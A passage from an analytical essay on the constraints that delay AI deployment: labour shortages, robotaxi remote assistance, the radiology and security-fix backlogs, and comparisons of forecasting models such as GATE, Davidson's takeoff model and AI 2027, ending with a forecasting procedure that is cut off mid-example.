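Data centre developers can also outbid other employers more easily. If electricians' wages make up 3% of the cost of a data centre full of expensive chips, doubling those wages raises the total cost by 3%. A household that wants a car charger is much more sensitive to the electrician's bill. The same shortage could limit the installation of home chargers without limiting the construction of AI data centres, so a forecaster has to ask which buyers will go without. A developer waiting five years for a gas turbine also has time to train an electrician from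 scratch.

### Remote assistance for robotaxis

A Waymo car may stop and send a request for advice to a remote worker when its software can't resolve a situation. The worker answers questions but does not steer the car. Hubbard counts 161,824 of these stops in California in the third quarter of 2026, or about 4 per 100 rides. The rate per ride rose from about 3.3 per 100 in the previous quarter because the cars drove more miles without passengers. The rate per mile did not change.

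The table shows what tenfold growth would require at the present rate per mile, assuming each stop takes ten minutes of a worker's time, which is probably generous.

| California, per quarter | Third quarter of 2026 | Ten times the miles |
|---|---|---|
| Miles driven | 33.3 million | 333 million |
| Remote-assistance stops | 161,824 | 1.62 million |
| Stops per hour, on average | 73 | 733 |
| Workers busy at any moment, on average | 12 | 122 |

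Waymo needs more workers on duty than the average number busy, because requests arrive unevenly. A common rule for call centres is:

Workers on duty = R + 2√R

R is the average number of busy workers. The rule gives 19 workers today and 144 after tenfold growth. Staff would need to grow only about 7.5-fold because random variation matters less in a larger operation.

The rule fails when many cars need help for the same reason, as in the San Francisco power cut of December 2025. A fleet ten times as large would have made roughly ten times as many requests. Waymo therefore has to staff for the busiest hour it wants to handle, or make its cars less likely to need help then.

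Staffing for tenfold growth looks affordable. Waymo's *Advice, Not Control: The Role of Remote Assistance* (2026) reports that about 70 agents were on duty worldwide at any given time in February, or one for every 43 cars in a fleet of 3,000 that drove more than four million miles a week. At California's rate of stops, each agent would handle one about every 36 minutes, so agents seem to have plenty of spare time in ordinary hours. If an agent costs $30 an hour, remote assistance costs less than 90 cents a ride, while revenue is roughly $17 a ride.

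At the same ratio, 30,000 cars would need 700 agents on duty, or about 2,900 full-time employees to cover every hour of the week. Waymo requires agents to have a driving licence and pass background checks and drug tests, and it could probably hire that many people without years of training. The 26 million robotaxis that RethinkX forecasts would need about 600,000 agents on duty, or 2.5 million employees, so the cars would have to need much less help for the forecast to come true.

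Stops per ride could fall somewhat without better driving. If 25% of miles were empty instead of 47.9%, and the rate of stops per mile stayed the same, there would be about 2.8 stops per 100 rides.

Politicians could make remote help for self-driving cars more expensive. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that about half of Waymo's remote agents work in the Philippines, and that no other self-driving company uses remote workers abroad. Senator Ed Markey questioned seven companies and asked federal regulators to investigate. A report from Markey's office (2026) argues that cars with nobody inside need much stricter safeguards for remote assistance than cars with a human backup. If regulators required agents to work in the United States, Waymo would have to replace about half of its agents, but remote help would still add little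 to the cost of each ride.

Robotaxis also need people at the depot. In *Cleaning Up Poop*, Reist (2026) interviews a worker about cleaning Waymo's cars, which passengers sometimes leave in a disgusting state. If cleaning and charging take half an hour per car per day, 3,000 cars need about 190 eight-hour shifts a day, nearly as many as the 210 needed to keep 70 agents on duty around the clock. *Driverless taxis still need workers, and that may shape robotaxi economics* (Salvador, 2026) describes research suggesting that robotaxis move work to different roles instead of removing it. Even so, robotaxis need far fewer workers per ride than taxis with drivers.

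One barrier that Agrawal and colleagues list is a shortage of skilled workers, which particularly affects state and local transport agencies. They cite a 2003 source for this shortage, which is weak evidence about today's fleets.

### Radiologists after Hinton's forecast

In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it was obvious that AI would read medical images better than radiologists within five years, or perhaps ten.

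AI had not caused a collapse in demand for American radiologists by 2025. Deena Mousa reported in the magazine Works in Progress that year that US training programmes offered a record 1,208 places, 4% more than in 2024, and that vacancy rates were at an all-time high. Radiologists earned $520,000 on average, 48% more than in 2015. But prices rose by about a third over the decade, so the real increase was only about 10%, and an ageing population would have raised demand for scans anyway. The figures therefore don't show that AI made radiologists more valuable.

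Mousa offers three explanations:

- AI systems that did well in tests often did worse in hospitals, and most could detect only problems that were common in their training data.
- Regulators and insurers were reluctant to approve or pay for systems that work without a doctor, so a radiologist still had to review the images.
- Reading images is only part of the job. In one study of three hospitals, radiologists spent 36% of their time on it, and much of the rest went on talking to patients and other doctors, supervising scans and teaching.

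If AI read every image instantly and radiologists spent all the time saved on their other work, which now takes 64% of their time, each could handle about 56% more patients (1 ÷ 0.64). Hospitals would then need fewer radiologists only if the number of scans grew by less than 56%, and it may well grow by more. Mousa notes that when digital images replaced film, radiologists became much faster, and imaging per insured patient rose by about 60% between 2000 and 2008.

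Hinton told the New York Times in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly in 2016 and had meant only image analysis. He thought he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. His forecast about images may yet prove right, but the advice to stop training radiologists was bad either way. Radiologists in the United States train for at least five years after medical school, so hospitals that had followed the advice would have had almost no newly qualified radiologists from about 2021. They would have needed at least another five years to recover.

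### A backlog of security fixes

Software security has the opposite pattern from radiology, because AI has greatly increased the work that reaches people. Under Project Glasswing, which began in April 2026, Anthropic gives selected organisations access to its strongest models to find flaws in important software. Anthropic also searches open-source software, whose code is public and often maintained by volunteers, and publishes a ledger of its findings.

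When the security company VulnCheck reviewed this ledger in November, it counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers, the people responsible for the software (Poireault, 2026, in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*). Anthropic's own dashboard lists 629 fixed flaws (Anthropic, 2026). The table shows the dashboard's counts on November 2.

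| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by AI | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Fixed | 629 |

Anthropic lacked enough people to validate the possible flaws it found in open-source software, according to its *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). People have reviewed only 17% of the possible flaws, and maintainers have fixed 12% of those reported to them. Anthropic calls human review the rate-limiting step. In October it responded with a scanner that maintainers can choose to use, and it has sent 3,225 findings directly to maintainers without an independent check.

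Sending reports directly to maintainers avoids Anthropic's own shortage of reviewers but gives maintainers more to check. According to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 reports as not being security flaws, confirmed six as minor and had yet to assess nine. If most reports to other projects are like these, finding more flaws will do little to speed up repairs.

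Estimates of how long repairs will take depend heavily on which count of fixes is right. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) reports that Anthropic's dashboard showed 421 fixes in early September. That count rose to 629 in about eight weeks. At that rate, maintainers would need a little over three years to clear the 4,458 flaws still open. The ledger shows only 15 new fixes over the same period, and at that rate the work would take about 50 years.

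The higher count is probably closer to the truth, though even by that count seven of every eight reported flaws remain unfixed. Anthropic updates the ledger infrequently, and VulnCheck itself has found 442 published flaws credited to the company, twice as many as the ledger marks as fixed. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) adds that the public figures leave out flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and fix in their own software. Not every open report needs urgent attention, either. Garrity found that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, had rated 91.5% of findings critical or high in severity, while maintainers rated only 51.3% that way.

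### What OpenAI's researchers can delegate

In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI measured how often its coding agents finish research work without human help. The study covers the company's own staff, who have access to some of the best agents available. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that the results vary widely between tasks.

| Task | Period | Estimated success without human help |
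|---|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs for problems | August 1–October 18 | 79% |
| Writing code that serves models to users | August 1–October 18 | 25% |
| Tasks that take a person 2–4 hours | March → October | 23% → 46% |
| Tasks that take a person 4–8 hours | March → October | 13% → 35% |

Researchers may also have become better at choosing what to delegate, so the increase since March doesn't measure the agents' ability alone.

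A success rate becomes a saving in labour only after someone has checked the results. Suppose a task takes a person h hours, checking the agent's work takes r hours, and the agent succeeds with probability p. If the person redoes every failed task from the beginning:

Expected human time = r + (1 − p) × h

For a three-hour task with half an hour of checking, a 79% success rate reduces human time to about 1.1 hours, while a 25% success rate reduces it only to 2.75 hours. Delegation saves time when checking takes less time than the success rate multiplied by the time a person would need to do the task. At a 25% success rate, checking the three-hour task must therefore take less than 45 minutes. Failed attempts are sometimes useful, which would make delegation more worthwhile, but the person checking also misses some mistakes, which would make it less so.

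Researchers also have to find time to check the agents' work. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day. A researcher who only checked their work for an eight-hour day would have about 1.4 hours for each of those agent workdays. OpenAI's staff complained about poor-quality output and the agents' research judgment, yet the median respondent to a survey would give up 40% of their team's headcount to keep using them. Most of these researchers evidently think the agents save more labour than they create.

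### How the slowest task limits output

Economists have a standard way to describe jobs in which automating one task leaves another as the limit. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied it to AI in a 2017 paper on economic growth. For two tasks, the formula is:

Y = (a₁x₁^ρ + a₂x₂^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1) / σ

Y is output, x₁ and x₂ are the amounts of each task done, and a₁ and a₂ are weights that sum to 1. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of the other. When σ is below 1, the tasks are poor substitutes, and output depends mostly on the slower one. As σ approaches zero, output approaches the smaller of x₁ and x₂, as in the simple model that sets adoption at the lowest of several ceilings.

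Suppose a security team gives equal weight to finding flaws and fixing them, and AI speeds up only the finding. Extra findings help a little, because the team can choose the most dangerous flaws to fix first, so σ might be about 0.5. The table compares this case with two others.

| Speed of finding flaws | Output if σ is close to 0 | Output if σ = 0.5 | Output if σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
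| 2 | 1 | 1.33 | 1.46 |
| 10 | 1 | 1.82 | 4.33 |
| 100 | 1 | 1.98 | 30.25 |
| Unlimited | 1 | 2 | Unlimited |

When σ is 0.5, making one task infinitely fast only doubles output, because the other task still limits it. Extra work on the slower task also becomes more valuable. When finding flaws becomes ten times faster, an extra hour of fixing them adds 3.3 times as much output as before, so the team has a strong reason to pay for more fixing.

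Moving people to the slower task raises the limit on output. If half the team had been looking for flaws and that half switches to fixing them, maximum output is four times the original level instead of twice. Reassigning people is easier within one company than across open-source software, where Anthropic finds the flaws and volunteers it doesn't employ have to fix them.

The value of σ is hard to measure, and it can change when people redesign the work. Factory owners, for example, gained much more from electric motors once they rearranged their machines to suit the motors. A forecaster who estimates σ from today's jobs will therefore tend to overstate how long the slowest task holds output back.

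### Whether AI can supply the missing labour

AI may also do the slow tasks, which is already plausible for checking and other office work. OpenAI's agents finish most of the monitoring tasks that researchers give them, and their success on longer tasks more than doubled in seven months. The Rundown AI also reports that METR found Anthropic's models were improving at 1.9 times their historical rate on clearly defined tasks (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration. Its assessment was not a controlled experiment, but it suggests that AI is speeding up research despite the need for human checking.

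Automated checking works best where a computer can confirm that an answer is correct. In October, OpenAI released formal versions of many mathematical proofs, which software can verify line by line. People still found mistakes in the wider release. The next day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen others.

Software repairs are hard to verify, because a repair can pass every test and still leave attackers another way in. Gooding (2026) writes in *Anthropic Gives Open Source Maintainers a Fast Track to Mythos Vulnerability Findings* that Anthropic's scanner now sends maintainers proposed fixes along with its reports. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to repair six serious and complex flaws. Few of the repairs blocked every known attack without wrongly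 changing what the program did. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models, and six difficult cases are weak evidence about routine flaws. AI can probably reduce the backlog of simple repairs now, but experienced programmers still need to check the difficult ones. Better AI won't by itself remove legal requirements for a human reviewer.

AI can replace some of the labour of running robotaxis by reducing how often the cars need human help. The rate of stops per mile in California has not changed, so there is no sign of this yet, though two quarters are too few to establish a trend. Automating the cleaning and charging of the cars would require machines that can do physical work in a depot.

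AI is least able to replace the people who build and install equipment. It can help with designs, schedules and permit applications, but electricians still have to pull cables through half-finished buildings. It could also help teach apprentices, which might ease the shortage of instructors. But a typical four-year apprenticeship includes about 8,000 hours of paid work and 576 hours in class, so even an AI tutor that eliminated the classroom hours would shorten the training by about 7%.

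## What models of AI deployment assume about constraints

A lack of permits, power or people to check its work may delay the use of an AI system for years after it can do a job. Some forecasters mainly try to predict this delay, while others leave it out to keep their models manageable. This difference is one reason well-known accounts of AI's future put its large economic effects anywhere from about 2028 to several decades away.

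### Narayanan and Kapoor's four stages

In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predict slower change than the other accounts do. They call AI "normal" because they expect it to change the world over decades, as electricity and the internet did. They divide the path from research to economic effect into four stages: invention of new methods, such as large language models; innovation, which turns those methods into products; adoption; and diffusion, which may require new company structures, habits and laws.

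Each stage has its own limit on how fast it can go, so faster research may barely shorten the total time. Suppose a method takes one year to invent, one year to turn into a product and eight years to spread through an industry. If AI made the first two stages ten times faster, the total would fall only from 10 years to 8.2.

The essay's argument depends mainly on two constraints, the need for safety in high-stakes uses and how slowly organisations change. Narayanan and Kapoor attach no equations or probabilities to them, and describe their view as the median outcome. This makes their account hard to test, because their "decades" could mean 20 years or 50.

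### Two models driven by computing power

*GATE* (2025) describes Epoch AI's economic model of AI automation. In the model, investment in chips and research increases "effective compute", meaning computing power adjusted for better algorithms. More effective compute lets AI do a larger share of the economy's tasks and lets more copies of it run at once. This raises output, part of which pays for more chips and research.

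In the model, expanding the stock of chips quickly costs disproportionately more than expanding it slowly, which represents shortages of factories and equipment. A single number, ρ, sets how much the tasks AI can't do hold back the rest, as in the slowest-task model. The user chooses whether displaced workers move at once to the remaining tasks or leave the labour force for good.

In Epoch AI's GATE model, a single imaginary planner directs all investment to give people the most valuable consumption over time. Companies don't decide whether to adopt AI, so habit, distrust and union contracts can't delay adoption. Epoch AI says later versions could add rules that protect occupations such as lawyers and judges. It also acknowledges that rising costs only partly capture shortages of electricity and chip factories, and that leaving out data could make automation arrive too early in the model.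 However, GATE may understate the economic gains because it ignores AI's effect on research outside AI.

Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, estimates how long AI would take to go from being able to readily automate 20% of the world's cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value, to being able to automate all of them. He estimates that the second level needs about 10,000 times as much effective compute as the first. Human investment alone would increase effective compute about tenfold every two years, so the transition would take eight years. His full model adds bottlenecks, which lengthen this to about 12 years, and then AI's own contribution to research, which shortens it to about five. After varying the inputs over 10,000 runs, he gets a median of roughly three years, with a 10% chance of less than ten months and a 10% chance of more than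 12 years.

Davidson's model covers most constraints on deployment in its definition of "readily". A task counts only if companies would profit from reorganising their work around AI and could do so within a year if they made it a priority. The model doesn't simulate whether they would make it a priority. It also assumes no delay between developing an AI system and deploying it, and none while displaced workers find other work. Davidson therefore considers its growth figures too high. He judges that these and other frictions make the transition about 30% longer.

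A delay in deployment doesn't necessarily slow the transition, because it may only postpone it. Let T be the years between the two levels of capability, L₂₀ the wait before the economy uses the weaker AI, and L₁₀₀ the wait before it uses the stronger one:

Years between the two effects on the economy = T + L₁₀₀ − L₂₀

If T is three years and deployment is delayed five years at both levels, the effects arrive five years late but still three years apart. If the weaker AI is delayed four years and the stronger one only a year, both effects arrive at the same time. If the easiest tasks are delayed two years and the last ones, in hospitals and courts, are delayed ten, the transition takes 11 years. Davidson generally expects AI's impact to spread more slowly than its capabilities, but he also thinks much of the impact could come suddenly, after AI surpasses people and removes the delays itself.

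### The *AI 2027* scenario

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by Kokotajlo, Lifland and their colleagues, follows OpenBrain, a fictional company whose AI gradually takes over the company's research. The main constraint in the early chapters is inside the company. By March 2027, OpenBrain has the equivalent of 50,000 of the best human programmers working at 30 times human speed, yet its algorithms improve only four times as fast as before. Later, a shortage of computing power for experiments limits much stronger systems.

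In *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, Scott Alexander, who co-wrote the scenario, separates bottlenecks to AI progress, such as computing power, from bottlenecks to automation, such as regulations and the time it takes to build factories. If both are serious, AI and the economy can only improve each other a little at a time, and the process takes decades. In the scenario, OpenBrain escapes this cycle by improving its AI internally and keeping its best systems to itself, so slow adoption elsewhere hardly matters until the AI is already superhuman.

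Deployment then happens very fast. By October 2027, AI does 25% of the remote jobs that existed in 2024. In the ending where the race with China continues, OpenBrain releases a vastly superhuman system in 2028. The US drug regulator still reviews new drugs at an "excruciatingly slow" speed, but the US and Chinese governments create special economic zones where they waive most rules. By the end of 2028, factories in these zones make a million robots a month, roughly an eighth of the rate of world car production. The scenario therefore includes regulation, but governments suspend it where it would matter most because they are in an arms race.

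The scenario shows roughly the path its team considered the single most likely. Kokotajlo and Lifland report that the team's median dates for human-level AI ranged from 2028 to 2035. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the team's forecasts slightly earlier. One milestone in that forecast is an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. This milestone concerns deployment only at the company best placed to use the AI.

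The table shows how each account handles the main constraints.

| Constraint | Narayanan and Kapoor | *GATE* | Davidson | *AI 2027* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power | Not the main limit on impact | Main variable | Main variable | Limits research inside the company |
| Tasks AI can't do | People move to them | One fixed number, ρ | One fixed number | Research judgement, until AI learns it |
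| Reorganising work | Main limit | Left out | Possible within a year, by definition | AI manages it |
| Regulation | Main limit in high-stakes uses | Left out for occupations | Left out | Slows drugs, waived for factories |
| Factories and equipment | Past factories had to be redesigned | Fast expansion costs more | Limited capital holds back output | AI directs rapid construction |
| Workers changing jobs | Gradual | Immediate or never | Immediate | High pay attracts them |
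| Users' reluctance | Habits change slowly | Left out | Left out | Fades as trust in AI grows |

The two economic models leave out most of the constraints that held back robotaxis and home 3D printers. They estimate what AI could do by a certain date, much as RethinkX estimated what robotaxis could do after approval. Davidson and Epoch AI acknowledge this, but a reader who sees only the headline number could easily mistake it for a forecast of how much AI will be used.

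### The argument for slow deployment

The AI forecaster Matthew Barnett made an early version of this argument in *Three reasons to expect long AI timelines* (2021). He was forecasting when AI would transform the economy, so any delay in deployment pushed his date back. Two of his reasons concerned deployment. He argued that most technologies take decades to have a large effect after their invention, and that regulation could slow AI as it had slowed nuclear power. His third reason was that people overestimate how general recent progress in AI is.

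He shortened his forecast the following year and later co-founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work. His change of mind doesn't refute the argument about delays. However, the comparison with nuclear power was always weak for the many uses of AI that need no approval.

Narayanan and Kapoor base their argument about high-stakes uses on a list of about 50 applications that predict how individuals will behave or what will happen to them. The list includes tools for estimating criminal risk, insurance risk and the risk of child maltreatment. Most use statistical methods that are decades old, usually a simple formula with a few hand-picked inputs. Few use more complex methods, and none uses the kind of network behind today's chatbots. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that adoption in these areas lags invention by decades, largely because complex models fail in ways that are hard to catch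 in testing, as the hospital sepsis tool did.

The list is good evidence that agencies and insurers are cautious, but weaker evidence of a delay, because a simple formula may predict someone's behaviour almost as well as a complex model. If so, an agency loses little by keeping the formula. These tools are also weak evidence about uses in which a person can read the AI's answer and reject it.

For ordinary workplaces, the argument depends on unwritten knowledge. An AI system can't learn from public text how a particular company handles difficult customers. Each organisation may have to teach its own systems, and privacy rules can stop it from sharing what it learns, so progress in one company may do little to help others.

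Narayanan and Kapoor also think that tests make AI look more useful than it is, because the easiest tasks to test are the least like professional work. A high score on a bar exam shows that a model can answer questions about the law, but a lawyer also has to choose a strategy, and reasonable lawyers disagree about which one is right.

### The argument that AI will spread faster

AI reaches its users over networks and devices they already have, whereas electric motors needed new buildings and electric cars needed chargers. The supplier still needs chips and data centres, but a hundred thousand customers can start on the same day without installing anything.

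AI may also need less reorganisation. The AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, argues in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that a general AI system fits into existing work as a human assistant would, so a lawyer can consult it like a paralegal. The group cites surveys in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions and the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year. Most of these people didn't wait for their institutions to choose a system, buy it and train them.

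The AI Futures Project concludes that the most aggressive adopters determine the speed of AI deployment, and that Narayanan and Kapoor looked only at the most cautious ones. It considers AI companies, governments and armed forces the most important adopters. *Lab vs. Life*, an outside analysis of the debate, adds that start-ups or lightly regulated countries could adopt early and outcompete everyone else.

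This works where a fast adopter can take customers from a slow one. A software company that uses AI well can undercut its rivals within months. But a robotaxi company can't win over riders in a city that bans it, and patients rarely choose a hospital for its software. Average adopters still determine the national totals, however quickly the leaders move.

The two sides also disagree about learning. Self-driving cars needed two decades of careful road tests, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect that risky uses of AI will typically need similar testing. The AI Futures Project replies that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so an AI that learned as efficiently from experience would need far less testing. Such learning would speed up development, but a regulator may still want evidence that serious crashes are rare, and collecting it takes hundreds of millions of miles however quickly the AI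 learned.

The most ambitious claim is that AI will remove the bottlenecks to its own deployment. The AI Futures Project expects superintelligent AI to help companies influence bureaucracies and cut red tape, and to help build robots and refit factories. Even today's AI can draft a permit application, but it can do less when a city council understands the application and opposes the project.

Narayanan and Kapoor responded to criticism in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, though not point by point, because they thought it mostly didn't address what they had argued. They argue that many limits on AI lie outside the system, so it can't overcome them by improving its own design. They expect slow effects even if capabilities keep advancing rapidly, so they don't treat a disappointing new model as evidence for their view or a breakthrough as evidence against it. Their example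 of a slow-changing institution is air traffic control, which still uses mid-20th-century technology despite the obvious drawbacks.

Their reply is convincing about AI that improves only its own design, but less so about AI that helps people change laws or run organisations, since those activities directly affect the external limits. They also write that many of these limits should exist, so part of their forecast is a recommendation that governments and companies may not follow.

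One of Narayanan and Kapoor's examples supports both sides. Nearly a year after AI companies released "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, hardly anyone was using them. Then OpenAI released GPT-5, which chose the right kind of model automatically, and use rose dramatically. As Narayanan and Kapoor would expect, the better models had been available before people used them. But the obstacle disappeared when one company changed its product, and users didn't have to learn anything.

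The two teams later set out what they agree on in Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. The *AI 2027* team still expected radical change over the next decade, while Narayanan and Kapoor expected gradual yearly improvement.

### What the adoption figures show

The best regular data on business use of AI come from a government survey run every two weeks. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) puts the share of US businesses using AI at 17–20% between mid-December 2025 and early May 2026. TechInformed (2026) reports a share of just over 21% for the second quarter. Poleg's *Data Dashboard* follows the same survey to August 9, when about a fifth of the smallest firms and more than a third of the largest used AI.

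Older figures from this survey aren't comparable with newer ones. The Federal Reserve (2026) notes that until November 2025 the Census Bureau asked about AI used in producing goods or services, and that it now asks about AI used in any business function. Roughly 9% of firms used AI in mid-2025 under the old wording, and 18% did at the end of the year under the new wording. A forecaster who joined the two series would see adoption double in six months, although much of the increase came from the change in wording.

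Firms have become good at predicting their own adoption. In the third quarter of 2023, they expected the share using AI to grow by more than a quarter in six months, but it grew by 14%. In late 2025, just over 20% expected to be using AI within six months, and the actual share was very close to that. Managers know about their budgets, legal concerns and reluctant staff, so their predictions already reflect many of the constraints that models leave out. However, these predictions cover only six months and don't distinguish firms that use AI once from firms that depend on it.

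The measured share also depends on whether a survey covers firms or individuals. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) finds that 18% of firms used AI around the end of 2025, and that those firms had 32% of employment. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, reports that about 41% of individuals used generative AI for work in November 2025. If the last two figures are comparable, at least a fifth of the people using AI at work were in organisations that didn't report using it (9 ÷ 41 = 22%). This is only a rough check because the surveys cover somewhat different groups, but it supports the AI Futures Project's point that workers often adopt AI before their employers do.

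Many people use generative AI, but for a small share of their work hours. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a study which found that 40% of US adults used generative AI in August 2024, but that 0.5–3.5% of work hours involved it. Later research published by the St. Louis Fed put the share at 5.7% in August 2025. If about 40% of workers were using AI by then, the average user would have spent nearly six hours of a 40-hour week using it.

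The 2024 study estimated that this use raised labour productivity by 0.125–0.875%, which implies that AI saved about a quarter of the time people spent using it. At 5.7% of work hours, the same rate of saving would raise productivity by about 1.4%, which is substantial for such a new technology but far from an economic transformation.

Hours spent using AI are becoming a worse measure as AI agents improve. If someone spends ten minutes giving an agent a task and the agent works on it all night, only ten minutes are added to the total. The AI Futures Project also points out that a short conversation can matter a great deal if the user is a senior official setting trade policy. A forecaster now needs to know how much work people hand over to AI as well as how long they spend using it.

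### Why sign-ups, coding and hospitals differ

Some recent examples of adoption look much faster than the adoption measured in business surveys. Mark Zuckerberg said on October 21 that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts for Muse, Meta's personal AI agent, in a month and a half, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026). That is about 3% of adults in the two countries.

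Software projects have sped up even more. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), Jarred Sumner describes moving a program of about 535,000 lines from one programming language to another in 11 days, with one engineer supervising Anthropic's Claude. GitHub rebuilt the software behind its coding agent, more than 800,000 lines, in about three and a half months. Engineer's Codex reports in *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (2026) that the lead engineer thought this would once have taken a team one or two years. By that estimate, AI made the project roughly three to seven times faster.

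Hospitals still seem slow by comparison. The differences come largely from how many people have to agree and how quickly someone can tell whether the AI has done well.

A person can set up a Muse account without anyone else's approval, and Meta could promote the agent to people who already used its apps. The count of ten million accounts doesn't show how many people still use Muse or what they trust it to do. In the Tennessee school trial, nearly every student tried the AI tutor, but few asked it for help after a mistake. Muse would be stronger evidence if people regularly let it handle purchases or appointments without checking. *Is AI as Normal Technology a Misnomer* reports that Narayanan would significantly change his view if a fairly general personal assistant worked without special setup in 2025–26. Muse might meet that test, but the number of accounts doesn't show whether it does.

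A software rewrite needs few people's agreement, and customers may never notice it. The goal is also unusually clear, because the new program has to do what the old one did. Engineers can run both and compare the results within minutes. Designing a new product takes longer because the company has to find out what people want, and AI speeds up only part of that work.

A hospital can adopt some uses of AI quickly and others slowly. A doctor who asks a chatbot to look for problems in a treatment plan needs nobody's agreement and can judge the answer immediately. A hospital that installs a sepsis alarm needs managers, technical staff and doctors to cooperate, and may need months of patient records to find out whether the alarm helps. The two sides in this debate have partly been describing different kinds of decision. The AI Futures Project is right that individual professionals can adopt AI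 very quickly, but as Narayanan and Kapoor rightly argue, we can't infer much from that about when a hospital will let AI act without them.

### What the 2026 expert survey measured

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives much later dates than *AI 2027*. Between April 20 and May 11, 2026, the institute surveyed its panel about artificial general intelligence (AGI). The panel includes AI experts and "superforecasters", people with a strong record of predicting events.

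The definition requires "a commercially available AI system" that "can outperform the 90th percentile professional human employee in every primarily non-physical occupation". The comparison is with people's performance in 2025, across all sectors, and the AI must outperform them "on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks" in each occupation. Running it must also cost "no more than 5x the cost of equivalent human labor". The milestone counts as reached when more than half the panel agrees that such a system exists.

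The median expert put the chance of this happening before 2100 at 80%. Assuming it happens, the median expert date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median date of 2047.

Accounting for the condition makes the forecast later. For someone who gave the experts' median answers, the overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5% (0.5 ÷ 0.8). That percentage is halfway between the figures for 2050 and 2065, which puts the date around 2057.

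The question mostly measures capability. "Commercially available" adds the step of turning an invention into a product, and could include a delay if a government blocked the product's release. The cost limit rules out systems that only a laboratory could afford, though a company might not replace its staff with AI that costs five times as much. The definition doesn't require any company to use the system. On this reading, widespread replacement of professionals could come well after 2050.

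Deployment could also come before the milestone in most occupations. The milestone requires the system to beat a very good professional in every non-physical job, so a single occupation where AI still fell short could delay it for years after AI had taken over much of the work in others. The milestone's date is therefore a poor guide to when deployment will happen, which could be earlier or later.

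The panel may also be too cautious about near-term progress. It forecast the length of software tasks that the best AI would complete 80% of the time by the end of 2026. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 hours among superforecasters. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos model.

In the same survey, the Forecasting Research Institute came closer to asking about deployment when it asked how AI's effect on society by 2040 would compare with that of earlier technologies. On average, experts gave a 35% chance that it would be comparable to electricity's and a 35% chance that it would be larger. Many of them evidently expect AI to transform society years before it can outperform top professionals in every occupation.

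## How to put constraints into an adoption forecast: a worked AI example

A forecaster can account for constraints without modelling the whole economy. For a single use of AI, a short calculation is enough if it includes what would hold adoption back and who could change that.

### The procedure

1. Choose a unit of adoption that someone can count. "Hospitals using AI" covers a hospital with one chatbot account and a hospital where AI reads every scan, so the share of scans is a better unit.
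2. Draw the curve that adoption would follow if nothing new got in its way, usually by extending the recent trend.
3. List what the target scale would require. Multiply the amount of each input that one unit needs by the number of units.
4. Estimate how much adoption each input could support today, how fast that ceiling is rising, and the lead time for raising it further.
5. For each year, take the lowest figure among the trend and the ceilings.
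6. Ask who could relax the binding constraint, what they would gain or lose, and how soon they could act.
7. Give each of the main outcomes a probability.

An S-curve fitted to past adoption is a risky choice for step 2. If a constraint has already slowed adoption, the fitted curve reflects it, and adding the same constraint in step 4 counts it twice. Fitted curves also tend to level off too early. *Forecasting* (2020), a review of forecasting methods, advises choosing the fit with the highest ceiling.

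Checklists help with step 3 but can have gaps. In its 2023 energy outlook, McKinsey examined five low-carbon technologies for six kinds of bottleneck: materials, manufacturing and labour, land, infrastructure, cost, and investment. Permits appear only under land, and no category covers whether people want the product at a competitive price. Someone using this list to forecast home 3D printing could have missed the main problem, which was weak demand.

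McKinsey also found possible solutions for 11 of the 16 bottlenecks it identified, which is why step 6 matters. In his CleanTechnica article, Barnard suggests asking who benefits from solving a shortage, what substitutes exist and how quickly manufacturers can expand.

### An illustrative forecast: AI and regulated cases

Suppose AI can decide a class of routine cases, such as renewals of common prescriptions. Each jurisdiction must approve this use first, and the rules require a qualified person to check every decision. The country has 100 million of these cases a year. All the numbers in this example are invented.

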